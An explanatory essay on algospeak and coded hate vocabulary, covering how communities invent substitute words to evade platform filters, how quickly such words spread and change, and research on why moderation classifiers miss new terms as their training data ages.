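In autumn 2026, two writers argued that people should give up coded words. Grierson (2026) wrote in *Say what?*, an opinion piece in a Canadian student newspaper, that algospeak causes misunderstandings and trivializes serious subjects, and that the restrictions it is meant to evade may not exist. Then, on October 6, the technology writer Anil Dash objected in *We are going to kill “unalive”* (Dash, 2026) that a generation had grown up letting platforms choose its words, and he urged people to say what they mean.

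Dash's most practical argument is that coded words also get past the filters people use to protect themselves. Someone who has been raped may set an app to hide posts containing the word "rape". If everyone writes "grape" or uses the emoji to evade a platform's keyword filter, that person will still see those posts.

Dash objects to words that people choose only because of an algorithm. Dash does not object to content warnings, abbreviations such as "SA" for sexual assault, or milder words that people use to keep some distance from a painful subject. This position allows many uses of "unalive", including by the mental health community that helped popularize it, but a reader usually can't tell why someone chose a word.

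Dash acknowledges that the penalties may exist only in people's minds, and that speaking plainly will take some courage. If TikTok doesn't penalize "suicide", creators can go back to using the word without losing anything. But if it does, the first people to follow Dash's advice will lose views or videos, and those who talk about suicide or sexual assault for a living have the most to lose.

Dash also suggests that AI systems trained on social media may have little information about genocide if people can't use the word there. BBC News points out that videos about Gaza are easy to find, so this overstates the restrictions. YouTube's published rules support Dash's side of the dispute, at least for non-graphic videos. Neither side has enough evidence to settle the dispute over TikTok. Ariana Jasmine Afshar, a political creator who joined in the "music festival" posts, told BBC News she had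 no idea whether the code words had made a difference.

### A code invented on purpose

"Unalive" spread through imitation, but some groups choose their coded words deliberately. In 2016, Google's Jigsaw unit was working on AI to detect abusive comments. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, responded with a campaign called "Operation Google". The Forward's *Online Racists Come Up With New Offensive Codewords* reports that they planned to write "google" in place of a slur for Black people and "Skypes" for Jews. Racists had previously marked Jewish names with triple parentheses, which outsiders had since learned to recognize.

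The campaign skipped the early steps of the cycle. Its organizers expected to face a filter, so they announced the substitutes all at once instead of finding them by trial and error. Brand names were also awkward to block, because a keyword filter that banned "google" would have hidden a huge number of harmless posts, many of them about Google, which made the filter.

But moderators can also learn the coded words from a public campaign. The Forward published some of them almost immediately, asked readers not to spread them, and doubted that the campaign would get past the software. It did not report how many abusive comments got through, so the campaign is evidence that people will invent words to defeat a particular AI system, but not that they succeeded.

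### How newcomers learn a dog whistle

Communities that use coded words to hide their meaning from outsiders still have to teach those words to new members. UC Irvine's *Multi-university study maps link between explicit and implicit antisemitic content* (2025) describes how this worked in two QAnon conspiracy theory forums that Reddit closed in 2018. The researchers compiled 892 openly antisemitic terms and 278 implicit ones, then mapped which terms appeared together.

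Fewer than 7% of the 34,500 users posted openly antisemitic content, and nearly all of them also used implicit terms. Another 27.95% used only implicit terms. Open and implicit terms often appeared in the same post or even the same sentence, so readers could learn what the implicit ones meant. The lead author, Dana Weinberg, described the combination as a dictionary for the group.

The explicit posts could also help a filter. A program that tracks which new words appear next to known slurs might find new dog whistles, if it has access to the posts before moderators delete them. The 27.95% figure calls for some caution, because a person can repeat an implicit term without knowing its second meaning.

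Users also teach each other coded words in public. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), by Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe, examines comments on a single TikTok video of Elon Musk's speech and controversial gesture at Donald Trump's inauguration. The *Daily Mail* posted the video in January 2025, and within days it had 70 million views and 131,000 comments.

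Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe collected comments by hand and sorted them into four groups: praise for Musk, comments in other languages, "us versus them" messages, and far-right coded language. The coded comments used emoji, numbers and symbols to refer to Nazi ideas or to demean Black and Hispanic people. Some users explained to others how to use the codes correctly, in public comments under a national newspaper's video.

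This shows that far-right users taught coded language on TikTok, but not how common the practice was. VOX-Pol's researchers chose the video for its high engagement, and they could collect only comments that were still online, so the number TikTok had already removed is unknown.

### From 4chan to larger platforms

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, has tracked several words as they spread beyond such communities. Benzoni (2026) uses "lexical laundering" to describe how words move from extremist forums into ordinary conversation while keeping their original meaning for insiders. When outsiders repeat these words, insiders can more easily deny that meaning.

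ISD searched more than 15 platforms and forums for about 1,000 keywords between September 2025 and March 2026. Only 30–50% of the matches were relevant, so a language model classified each post using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism. The final set contained about 305,000 posts that the model had judged antisemitic.

About a quarter came from 4chan, although ISD had kept only a fifth of the 4chan posts it collected. Of 47,119 posts in which users abused one another, 51% came from 4chan, and Benzoni estimates the true share at about 84%. The figure comes from counting each 4chan post five times:

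(5 × 51) / (5 × 51 + 49) = 84%.

But ISD also reduced several other large sources to a fifth of their size. The formula doesn't correct for this, so the true share is probably lower than 84%.

Benzoni describes four cases, ordered by how far each has spread:

| Case | Origin | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| A homophobic slur used as a suffix in antisemitic insults | 4chan | Nearly three quarters of uses stayed on 4chan |
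| "Gorillion", a made-up number that mocks the count of Jews murdered in the Holocaust | Already present on forums for years | Rose sharply from October 2023, mainly on X |
| "Goyslop", junk food that Jewish elites supposedly push on everyone else | 4chan | Almost entirely on forums through 2023, then surged on X and other platforms from late 2025 |
| "-maxxing", a suffix for optimizing something | Incel forums, where men blame women and their own looks for their lack of a partner | Mainstream slang, with searches peaking in early 2026 |

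The suffix in the first case is too openly offensive to pass off as harmless slang, and Benzoni thinks this is why it never spread. "Gorillion" means nothing to people who don't know the reference. It had existed for years before the war in Gaza brought it into wider use, though its use on 4chan hardly changed.

"Goyslop" changed more as it spread. "Goy" is a Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, and people who don't know it may take the whole term for ordinary internet slang. Health and wellness creators began using it in videos about nutrition. One creator used it in 37 videos within six months, and a single post drew 205,000 engagements. A candidate for governor of Florida applied it to school cafeteria food at a campaign event. Some users still use it to refer to the conspiracy theory, while others just mean bad food or, increasingly, bad television. One user on X complained that the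 term had become so popular that it had lost its original meaning.

Extremists also adopt slang that is already in everyday use. After "-maxxing" became common slang for self-improvement, they began attaching it to words about Jews and the Holocaust. Recognizing the suffix helps a filter very little, because most people who use it are talking about something harmless.

Benzoni's four cases don't establish his conclusion that blocklists, the word lists behind keyword filters, can't keep up. The cases are illustrations, and he gives no date on which any platform added any of the words to a list. Moderators seem to have had plenty of warning, since "goyslop" circulated on forums for roughly two years before its surge and "gorillion" also had a long history there. A filter operator who watched the forums would have time to find new words, but most words coined on 4chan die out, so the operator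 would have to guess which ones would spread. Benzoni recommends such monitoring, with sudden growth in an old forum word as an early warning.

Benzoni also argues that newer moderation systems, which compare posts by their embeddings instead of their exact wording, fail to catch coded words. He says a successful coded word is so close to normal talk about food or entertainment that it fools both the model and human readers. This is plausible for the same reason that "accountant" is hard to decode, but he reports no test of any such system.

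The argument is also weaker for posts that make the conspiracy theory explicit. One post that Benzoni quotes claims that Jews supply the food to keep other people unhealthy, and a model that processes the whole post can use that claim. A post that merely calls a burger "goyslop" contains no such claim. Its writer may not know about the conspiracy theory, in which case it isn't obvious that a filter should flag the post.

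ISD's own language model reached an F1 of 0.87 on hand-labeled samples. If 30–50% of the keyword matches were antisemitic, flagging every match would have given an F1 of only 0.46 to 0.67 on the same pool of posts. The model could evidently separate many hateful uses of these words from harmless ones. But every post it classified contained at least one keyword that ISD already knew, so the score doesn't measure how many hateful posts it would catch if they used only new coded words.

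## How fast coded vocabularies change

People can replace a coded word within minutes or keep it for years. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes players on a gaming platform who saw the filter mask a word and typed a substitute in the same conversation. "Unalive", by contrast, was still in use almost five years after it reached TikTok. Researchers have measured the speed of change in four ways:

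- New variants per banned term: how many altered spellings people produce after a platform acts against a word.
- Edit distance: how far each altered spelling is from the original.
- Lifetime: how long a community keeps using a word. *The structure of online social networks modulates the rate of lexical change* (2021) counts the months in which a community uses the word and leaves out any gaps.
- Reaction time: how long a platform takes to respond. This can mean the delay before it removes a particular post, or the delay before its filter covers a new word.

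Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. A program finds it by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two strings. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one and the first j characters of the other, then

D(i, j) = min{D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c},

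where c is 0 if the two latest characters match and 1 if they don't. The three options are to delete a character, to insert one, and to keep or substitute one. When one of the beginnings is empty, the distance is the length of the other.

*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) gives two variant spellings of "anorexia" in its title. "Anarexia" replaces the "o" with an "a", which is one edit. "Anarexyia" also inserts a "y", so it is two edits from the original.

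Edit distance is useful only for lexical variants. It can also be calculated for "accountant", but the result is unrelated to how hard the word is to decode.

### Instagram's hashtag ban

The best-known measurement comes from communities that present eating disorders as a lifestyle choice. In early 2012, journalists criticized social media companies for hosting such content. Instagram responded by blocking searches for some hashtags and showing a content advisory before the results for others. Gerrard (2018) cautions in *Beyond the hashtag* against treating these communities as simply harmful, because members also find support there and posts about recovery often appear alongside the others.

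In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied what happened to the hashtags. Instagram's interface returned no posts for the banned ones, so they started with nine related tags that still worked, collected posts for 30 days and looked at which other tags people used. After removing ambiguous tags and tags about recovery, they had 72, which they used to find 6.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014.

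Of the 200 most common tags in those posts, 17 were banned or carried a warning. The researchers wrote search patterns to find altered spellings of these 17 tags and checked the matches by hand. They found 672 variants and about 2.4 million posts containing an original tag or a variant.

Each tag had an average of 40 variants, and the variants became more complex. In three tags, a trend over time explained 20% to 34% of the variation in edit distance (measured by R²), which is a real trend but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Posts that used variants got 15 to 30% more engagement.

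Stewart and colleagues analyzed the same posts and grouped the variants by edit distance:

| Edit distance from the original | Different variants | Share of posts with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

The shares add up to more than the true total because one post can contain several variants. The growth came from the more distant spellings. In the researchers' models, the odds that a post contained a variant at distance 4 rose six- to eightfold per year, while the odds for distance 1 fell slightly.

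Rising edit distance is weak evidence that the tags were becoming harder to filter. Five of the six most common variants at distances 3 and 4 only added digits, underscores or extra copies of a letter. A filter that removes digits and underscores and collapses repeated letters would undo all five.

Much of the 15 to 30% engagement advantage may reflect who used variants and what else their posts contained. When Stewart and colleagues compared posts by the same member, each additional edit was associated with only about 1% more likes, and they found no clear difference in comments.

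### What the ban achieved

Other results from Chancellor and colleagues suggest that the ban had an effect. Use of the banned tags fell by an average of 52%, and altered spellings had an average of 70% fewer posts than the original tags.

This seems to conflict with Stewart and colleagues' report that 51% of the posts contained a variant and none of the original tags. Both can be true because an average over tags gives a rarely used tag the same weight as a popular one. A few very popular variants could account for most of the 51%.

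Some of those popular variants are probably not attempts at evasion. The three most common at distance 1 include the ordinary adjective for a person with bulimia and the plural of "eating disorder". Other variants are normal spellings in other languages. People would have used such tags without a ban, so the count of 672 overstates how many spellings people invented to evade the ban.

Even if all 672 variants appeared after the ban, people produced only about 22 a month across the 17 tags, few enough for a moderator to review in an afternoon. The search patterns probably missed some variants, and people might have invented more if Instagram had blocked each one promptly.

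The tags that carried only a warning could still be searched, but they are an imperfect comparison for the banned ones. Instagram chose which tags to ban, presumably starting with those it considered worst, so the two groups may have differed from the beginning. They also entered the data differently. A search for a warned tag could find a post with that tag, while a post with a banned tag was collected only if it also had a tag that still worked. If people changed how many other tags they added after the ban, the count for a banned tag would change even if its use did not. Because posts often have several tags, the counts for different tags also overlap and can't be added together.

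Twitter is a better comparison because it didn't restrict these hashtags. Stewart and colleagues collected 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that contained one of the original tags or a variant. Only 15.0% had a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. The share on Instagram rose by 13.1 percentage points after the ban, while the share on Twitter showed no statistically significant change. Only 23 of the 608 tweets with a variant used one at a distance greater than 1.

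The ban very likely caused much of the respelling on Instagram. The 15% on Twitter gives a rough idea of how often people use alternative spellings when there is no ban to avoid, although the two sites had somewhat different users and the Twitter sample covers only three months before the ban.

### Newcomers and respelling

Stewart and colleagues also found that newcomers, defined as members who had posted in the community for less than ten weeks, used variants more often than longer-standing members and chose ones further from the standard spelling. Individuals tended to go back to standard spellings as they stayed longer, but new arrivals kept raising the community's average.

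Members who went on to stay for at least ten weeks were also about 4% more likely to use a variant than those who soon left. The researchers suggest that newcomers may use extreme spellings to prove that they belong or to claim a tag as their own. Or the apparent newcomers may be people whose accounts Instagram had closed, returning under other names and taking more care. They can't tell from the data which explanation is right. If returning users explain the pattern, the vocabulary's growth is a direct response to enforcement, but if newcomers are proving that they belong, it could continue even if the filter did nothing.

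### SkinnyTok and other recent cases

In a similar ban in June 2025, TikTok blocked searches for "SkinnyTok", a hashtag for videos that promote extreme thinness. Marie Claire's *TikTok Banned SkinnyTok, But ‘Skniytok’ Quickly Took Its Place* reports that a day later, when a reporter typed "sk" into the app's search bar, TikTok suggested "Skniytok", a new spelling at an edit distance of 2 from the original. The suggestion led to a video asking for "toxic motivation", but TikTok displayed a warning when the reporter searched for the new spelling a third time.

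TikTok also seems to have reacted to the new spelling within about a day, though the case is often told as a failure of the ban. One reporter's searches show that TikTok's search suggestions were helping people find the spelling, but they can't show how many people used it or whether it existed before the ban. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue has recommended that TikTok add many more misspellings to its list of blocked terms and apply the list to hashtag suggestions, according to *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*, a review of policy proposals.

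Other hashtags last much longer. *#NoIDVape* compiled a list of vaping hashtags on TikTok in October 2024, and in November 2025 it used tags found through that search, including the one in its title, to collect 200 videos about illicit vaping. This suggests that some of the tags worked for more than a year, even though "no ID" barely hides its meaning. As with "unalive", a coded word may last only because the platform hasn't tried to block it.

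Posts with a hidden meaning can also last. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of how the far right uses popular sounds on TikTok, tracked 65 posts that presented hate as an ambiguous meme. Of these, 55 were still online in October and 49 in December. The coding may not explain their survival, since TikTok moderated posts with openly hateful sounds at about the same level as posts with more covert ones. Users may also have deleted some of the missing posts themselves.

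### How long words last

No one has a good estimate of how long a coded word typically lasts. The closest large study, *Making "fetch" happen* (Stewart and Eisenstein, 2018), covers slang. It analyzed 1.6 billion Reddit comments from June 2013 to May 2016 and identified 1,125 nonstandard words that grew in use over that period and 533 that grew and then declined. It dated each decline by fitting curves to the word's monthly frequency and finding where growth turned into decline.

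Stewart and Eisenstein found that words people could use in many different phrases grew faster and survived longer. They measured this variety by counting the distinct three-word sequences in which each word appeared and comparing the count with the number expected from the word's frequency. The number of people and communities using a word mattered less.

If the same holds for coded words, a flexible verb like "unalive" should outlast a joke that fits only one sentence. But filters don't target ordinary slang, and moderators notice a coded word more easily when it spreads widely.

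Techniques for creating coded words can outlast the words themselves. Erynn young argues in *@lgosp3@k* that algospeak is sustainable because of its strategies rather than any particular set of forms.

### How quickly platforms react

Even the most obvious violations can stay up for a few minutes. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined tweets posted shortly before Twitter changed owners in 2022. It searched for nine explicit terms of violent hate, which any keyword filter could have caught, and found five tweets that were violent hate and were still online when the data were collected, about ten minutes after posting. This shows that Twitter didn't block every such tweet immediately, but not what share it missed, because the data excluded tweets it had already removed.

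The most precise timings come from Chinese platforms, which remove posts under government requirements. *The Velocity of Censorship* (Zhu, Phipps and colleagues, 2013) checked the accounts of about 3,500 users of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, once a minute in the summer of 2012. Weibo returned a distinctive error message for posts it had removed, so the researchers could tell many of these from posts that users had deleted. Nearly 30% of the removals came within 30 minutes of posting and about 90% within a day, though some came weeks later.

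These times are probably shorter than average for Weibo, because the researchers chose users whose posts Weibo had often removed and whom it may have been watching closely. The times also measure how long a post lasted, not how long Weibo took to learn a new word.

*Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site* (2012) comes closer to measuring that second delay. It counted daily deletions of posts containing one coded word. Over 31 days, deletions averaged about two a day, except for one day when they jumped to 14. The paper attributed the jump to a backward search, in which moderators look up a word and remove older posts that contain it. A platform that learns a word late can still remove the posts it missed, but many people may have read them by then.

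A company can also add words to a blocklist quickly. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) found that YY, a Chinese live-streaming service, began blocking terms about the coronavirus on December 31, 2019, one day after doctors tried to warn the public. YY added 45 keywords that day and removed five of them in February, according to South China Morning Post's *WeChat reportedly censors messages about coronavirus even when they’re true*. YY had an easier task than a moderator looking for coded words, because it was blocking a new subject and willing to block neutral information along with criticism.

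### Posts without hashtags

A community can also stop using the part of a post that the platform monitors, such as hashtags. Gerrard avoided hashtag searches when looking for accounts that promoted eating disorders. On Instagram, she searched user names and profile descriptions, which the company did not restrict, and found 74 public accounts. On Tumblr, a blogging platform, she followed related topics and found 50 more accounts through the site's recommendations. Of the 2,612 posts she analyzed, only 779 had a hashtag.

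| Platform | Posts | Posts with hashtags | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1,612 | 561 | 35% |
| Tumblr | 1,000 | 218 | 22% |

Members identified each other through details in their profiles and the style of their images. Some also wrote disclaimers saying they didn't promote anything, which Gerrard interprets as messages to moderators.

Gerrard argues that members avoided hashtags because they knew platforms were watching them. That is plausible, but the study has no earlier count to show that hashtag use fell. Hashtags were also rarer on Tumblr than on Instagram, even though Tumblr blocked no searches and only showed a message offering support, so people may have left them out for other reasons, such as already having followers who would see their posts.

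Posts without hashtags are normally harder for strangers to find, but recommendation systems can still deliver them. Tumblr and Pinterest emailed Gerrard related content, and Instagram began recommending similar posts after she saved some. *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole* (Little, 2026) reported that TikTok's algorithm still served pro-eating disorder videos after the SkinnyTok ban. Blocking a search term does little for people who receive the content without searching for it.

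This also limits what the Instagram figures can show. If people kept posting without the banned tag, its use could fall by 52% with no fall in the activity behind it. Researchers who collect posts by hashtag could not tell this apart from a real decline. The problem is wider on TikTok because people combine disguises across text, images and sound, as *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) describes.

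### Failed words and unpublished lists

Most studies find coded words after they have become popular, which creates survivorship bias. Suppose a community invents 100 words, of which 90 disappear after a month and ten last for two years. The average lifetime is

(90 × 1 + 10 × 24) / 100 = 3.3 months,

but a researcher who knows only about the ten survivors will report 24 months. The researcher will also conclude that the community invented ten words rather than 100. The bias therefore makes new words look rarer than they are and makes each one look more successful.

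Stewart and Eisenstein included only the 100,000 most common words on Reddit and acknowledge that this may exclude rare innovations. A word that a dozen people tried for a week would appear in neither their 1,125 growing words nor their 533 declining ones, so these counts don't mean that two out of three new words succeed. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of coded language in Chinese online reviews, likewise acknowledges that its data underrepresent rare and highly novel forms and miss any that appeared after collection ended.

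Posts that get caught disappear from the data in the same way. *Digital mental health and hidden support* reports that the vast majority of the self-injury content it examined on TikTok had bypassed moderation, and that none of the posts carried a warning. But the study could only sample posts that were still available, so the result doesn't measure how often evasion succeeds.

How fast platforms change their lists of banned words is even harder to observe, because they rarely publish them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that TikTok bans hashtags "routinely (and quietly)", and Gerrard cites research showing that the banned terms on Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr varied from day to day.

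Outsiders can test whether a search for a word works, but they learn only the word's status that day. Zhu and colleagues cite an altered form of "Communist Party" that Weibo was blocking on April 4, 2011 but not on October 20. Weibo could have lifted the block at any time in those six and a half months.

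## Why classifiers trained on older text miss new words

A keyword filter misses a new word until somebody adds it to the list. A trained classifier has a similar weakness because it learns from a fixed sample of labeled posts, none written after a certain date.

### How one word can decide a score

In a classifier that uses word counts, every weight can start at zero. During training, the program scores a labeled post, compares the result with the label, and adjusts the weight of each word:

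change in wᵢ = η × (y − p) × xᵢ

Here y is 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, η is a small constant that sets the step size, and p and xᵢ are the calculated probability and the prominence of word i, as before. The weight of "kill" increases if the word appears mainly in threats. If no training post contains "unalive", xᵢ is always zero for that word, so its weight never changes.

Suppose training ends with b = −3 and weights of 4.0 for "kill", 0.5 for "you" and 0.8 for "tonight". Two versions of the same threat then get very different scores:

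| Post | Sum | Probability | Flagged at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will kill you tonight" | −3 + 4.0 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 | 0.91 | Yes |
| "I will unalive you tonight" | −3 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.8 = −1.7 | 0.15 | No |

The score drops sharply because most of the weight was on one word. If the weights were 2.0, 1.5 and 1.8, the first version would still score 0.91, but the second would score 0.57. A lower threshold would then catch both, but it would also catch more harmless posts that contain "you" and "tonight".

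A classifier built on a pre-trained language model is usually less brittle, but it still learns from the labeled sample which posts break the rule.

### Two kinds of drift

Let x be a post and y its correct label. The probability of seeing a given post with a given label is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where P(x) is how often people write such a post and P(y | x) is the chance that a post with that text breaks the rule. Drift can change either factor. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, call a change in P(x) alone "virtual" drift and a change in P(y | x) "real" drift.

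When spammers first wrote "V1agra", the distribution of input text, P(x), changed because a string that had hardly existed became common. Anyone shown such a message a year earlier would also have called it spam, so the correct label hadn't changed and the classifier only lacked examples of the new spelling.

"Snowflake" still means an ice crystal, but it has also become a political insult. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled 19 English words of this kind, which gained or lost a derogatory sense while keeping a harmless one. They started with 21,263 candidates, but their filters were strict and excluded very common words, so 19 is not an estimate of how many such words exist.

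Suppose 1,000 posts a month contain "snowflake" and 300 of them are abusive, whereas in the training data only 10 in every 1,000 were. The classifier has learned from many examples that the word is harmless, so the old data biases it towards missing the abusive posts. New labels help less than they did with "V1agra", because a filter that relies on the word alone must either flag all 1,000 posts, with a precision of 0.30, or miss all 300 abusive ones.

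A change in meaning is also harder to notice than a new word. A program can list strings it has never encountered, but somebody has to read the posts to find out that a familiar word has a new use. P(y | x) can change even if nobody writes differently, as in Justen and colleagues' example of a newspaper that raises its threshold for rejecting comments.

The two kinds of drift often occur together. When "snowflake" became an insult, it also began to appear next to different words, which a classifier that processes the whole post can use as clues. A change in P(y | x) does the most damage when the surrounding text gives no clue, as in "long day, accountant life".

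### Why random test sets flatter a classifier

Researchers usually shuffle their labeled posts, train on about 80% and test on the rest. Suppose a coded word first appears in October and 50 posts contain it by December. A random split puts about 40 of them in the training set and 10 in the test set. The classifier learns the word from the 40 and may get all 10 right, although a classifier deployed in September would have had no examples of the word.

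Splitting the data by date corrects this. If the training data ends in September, all 50 posts go into the test set. But later posts also bring new topics, and moderators may have changed their standards, so a lower score doesn't show that new words caused the drop.

Splitting the data by keyword comes closer to isolating the effect of vocabulary. All posts collected with the same keyword go on the same side of the split, so the classifier is tested on words it didn't see in training. Firoozfar and colleagues tested their two trained classifiers this way, and both had a macro-F1 of about 0.67. A keyword split doesn't test the effect of time, because the training and test posts can come from the same month.

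### How much accuracy falls

Justen and colleagues compared random and dated training data using 256,173 reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators checked every comment before publication, and the data includes the 16,850 they rejected. Collections of public posts, by contrast, are often missing the worst material.

One classifier was trained on comments from before November 2019, when the test period began, and another on the same number of comments from all 20 months of data. Both were then tested on the same later comments, none of which had been used for training. The classifier trained only on older comments had an F1 of 0.590, and the other had an F1 of 0.632.

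The monthly results show when the gap opened:

| Month | Training data from all 20 months | Older training data only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

The gap between the two classifiers had almost closed by January, then jumped in March as the pandemic dominated the news. Between November and June, the classifier with older data lost 0.182. The one with newer data lost 0.121, about two thirds as much, even though its training data included examples from the test period. Later comments may have been harder to classify, although only a third of that classifier's training data came from those months.

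Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared random and dated splits on five collections of posts. The table gives macro-F1 for classifiers built on pre-trained language models:

| Collection | Period covered | Random split | Split by date | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 | 0.169 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 | 0.097 |
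| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.008 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.005 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.007 |

Losses were small over short periods and usually larger over long ones. The Chinese collection was the exception, with almost no loss over eight years.

The English classifier failed mostly by missing abuse. A version with extra training on hate speech caught 84% of the abusive tweets in the random test set but only 40% in the dated one, while its precision rose slightly. The later tweets don't seem to have been inherently harder to classify. A language model with no training on this collection did better on the dated test set than on the random one, probably because the later tweets contained more swearing.

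Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, found a smaller loss, averaging 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. They took their tweets from the same English collection, so this isn't independent confirmation. Part of the loss came from the two training sets having different shares of hateful tweets, and it shrank when the researchers made the shares equal. The language models they started from had already processed text from the test period, but this evidently didn't make up for the missing labels.

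More recent results are mixed. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments, and set its threshold to catch about 85% of toxic ones. It caught 84.5% of the toxic comments from 2017. Missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments, but the later sample also seems to have contained a higher proportion of toxic comments.

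The same type of classifier did much worse on DynaHate, which includes hate speech people wrote to fool a model. It caught 71%, although the researchers had again aimed for 85%. This suggests that deliberate evasion reduces detection more than the passage of time does, but the test and training data also differed in source, subject, and what counted as a violation.

The researchers' alarm for changes in the text compared how often short sequences of characters appeared. The distance between these frequencies was 0.08 for Civil Comments and 0.28 for DynaHate, both below the alarm threshold of 0.30. An operator who monitored only the text would have had no warning in either case.

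*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and found that most got worse at detecting hateful posts over that period. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Many of the models had training text from most or all of those years, so the study doesn't test the effect of old training data.

Much of the decline probably comes from a drop in the share of hateful posts in the sample. When hateful posts are rarer, the same error rates produce a lower F1 on them. We can estimate the drop from the scores of one small model that never identified a hateful post correctly, presumably because it labeled everything harmless. If s is the share of posts that are harmless, such a model has an F1 on harmless posts of 2s / (1 + s). Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that the share of hateful posts fell from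 about 50% to 29%. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 error rates, its F1 on hateful posts would still have dropped to roughly 0.63.

### New words or new topics

Most of the new vocabulary in these studies is not coded. Justen and colleagues listed the most frequent words that first appeared during their test period. "Corona" appeared 3,019 times in March and April 2020, and the list for those months is largely words for the virus, masks and lockdowns. Commenters used these words because the news had changed, not to get past a moderator.

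In the English collection with the largest loss, many of the later abusive tweets attacked contestants on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show. Jin and colleagues found that the classifier often missed tweets that insulted a contestant by name, but tended to catch those that also contained words such as "girls" or "blondes". Although a contestant's name isn't a coded word, the classifier has no reason to connect it with abuse, just as with "unalive" in the toy example. The Chinese collection came from searches for general terms such as "feminism" rather than the names of current events, which may be why the classifier trained on it held up for eight years.

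Jin and colleagues' test only partly supports their conclusion that changing topics caused most of the losses. When they removed words tied to particular topics, the loss for their best English classifier fell from 0.129 to 0.097, so about three quarters of it remained. They may have missed some topical words, and they didn't measure other kinds of language change.

None of these studies counted how many of the missed posts contained coded words, so their figures show how a classifier's performance declines as its training data ages, but not how much of the decline comes from evasion. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026), a study of Chinese slang, describes itself as one of the few works to examine whether models can detect toxic new words.

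Di Bonaventura and colleagues did test new words directly, using 341 pairs of sentences in which one sentence had an ordinary word and the other a recently coined word with the same meaning. Google's comment-scoring service, Perspective, classified the two sentences differently in only 2.9% of the pairs, or about ten. But the new words were general vocabulary such as "doomscrolling", not substitutes for slurs. Replacing "tonight" in the toy example would also have made little difference.

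### Perspective and the dog-whistle test

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) took 237 hateful sentence templates with a gap for a group's name, and filled the gap with a standard name, a slur or a dog whistle. One dog whistle is "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most people but "Jewish" to some antisemites. They then used Perspective to score the resulting 7,665 sentences.

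Sentences with dog whistles got the lowest average scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity. This was true for racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms, even though the rest of each sentence was just as hateful as in the versions without dog whistles.

Slurs also scored lower on average than standard group names. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective didn't recognize some slurs as referring to a group. If so, some of the apparent success of coded words comes from the classifier failing to recognize rare words.

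Age can't fully explain the low scores either, because "cosmopolitan" is much older than Perspective, which had probably processed many harmless uses of it. The test is also a limited measure of evasion, because the researchers reported average scores rather than how many sentences would pass a given threshold, and because people who use dog whistles to hide their meaning are unlikely to put them in openly hateful sentences.

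Researchers had often run such tests on Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google unit, launched in 2017 to rate short texts from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* used it to screen reader comments and that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak in 2021. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to check their models' output and remove harmful training data.

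Jigsaw's early tests found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, probably because "gay" appeared in so many abusive training comments that the classifier learned to treat the word as evidence of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a 2021 test in which an English insult scored 0.97 and its Hindi equivalent 0.10. Both errors came from what the classifier had or hadn't learned about particular words, not from attempts to evade it.

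Perspective scores from one year may not hold for the next, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a widely used set of prompts in 2023, about 10,000 had gone from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had gone the other way. The dog-whistle scores therefore apply to the version running when Mendelsohn and colleagues did their test.

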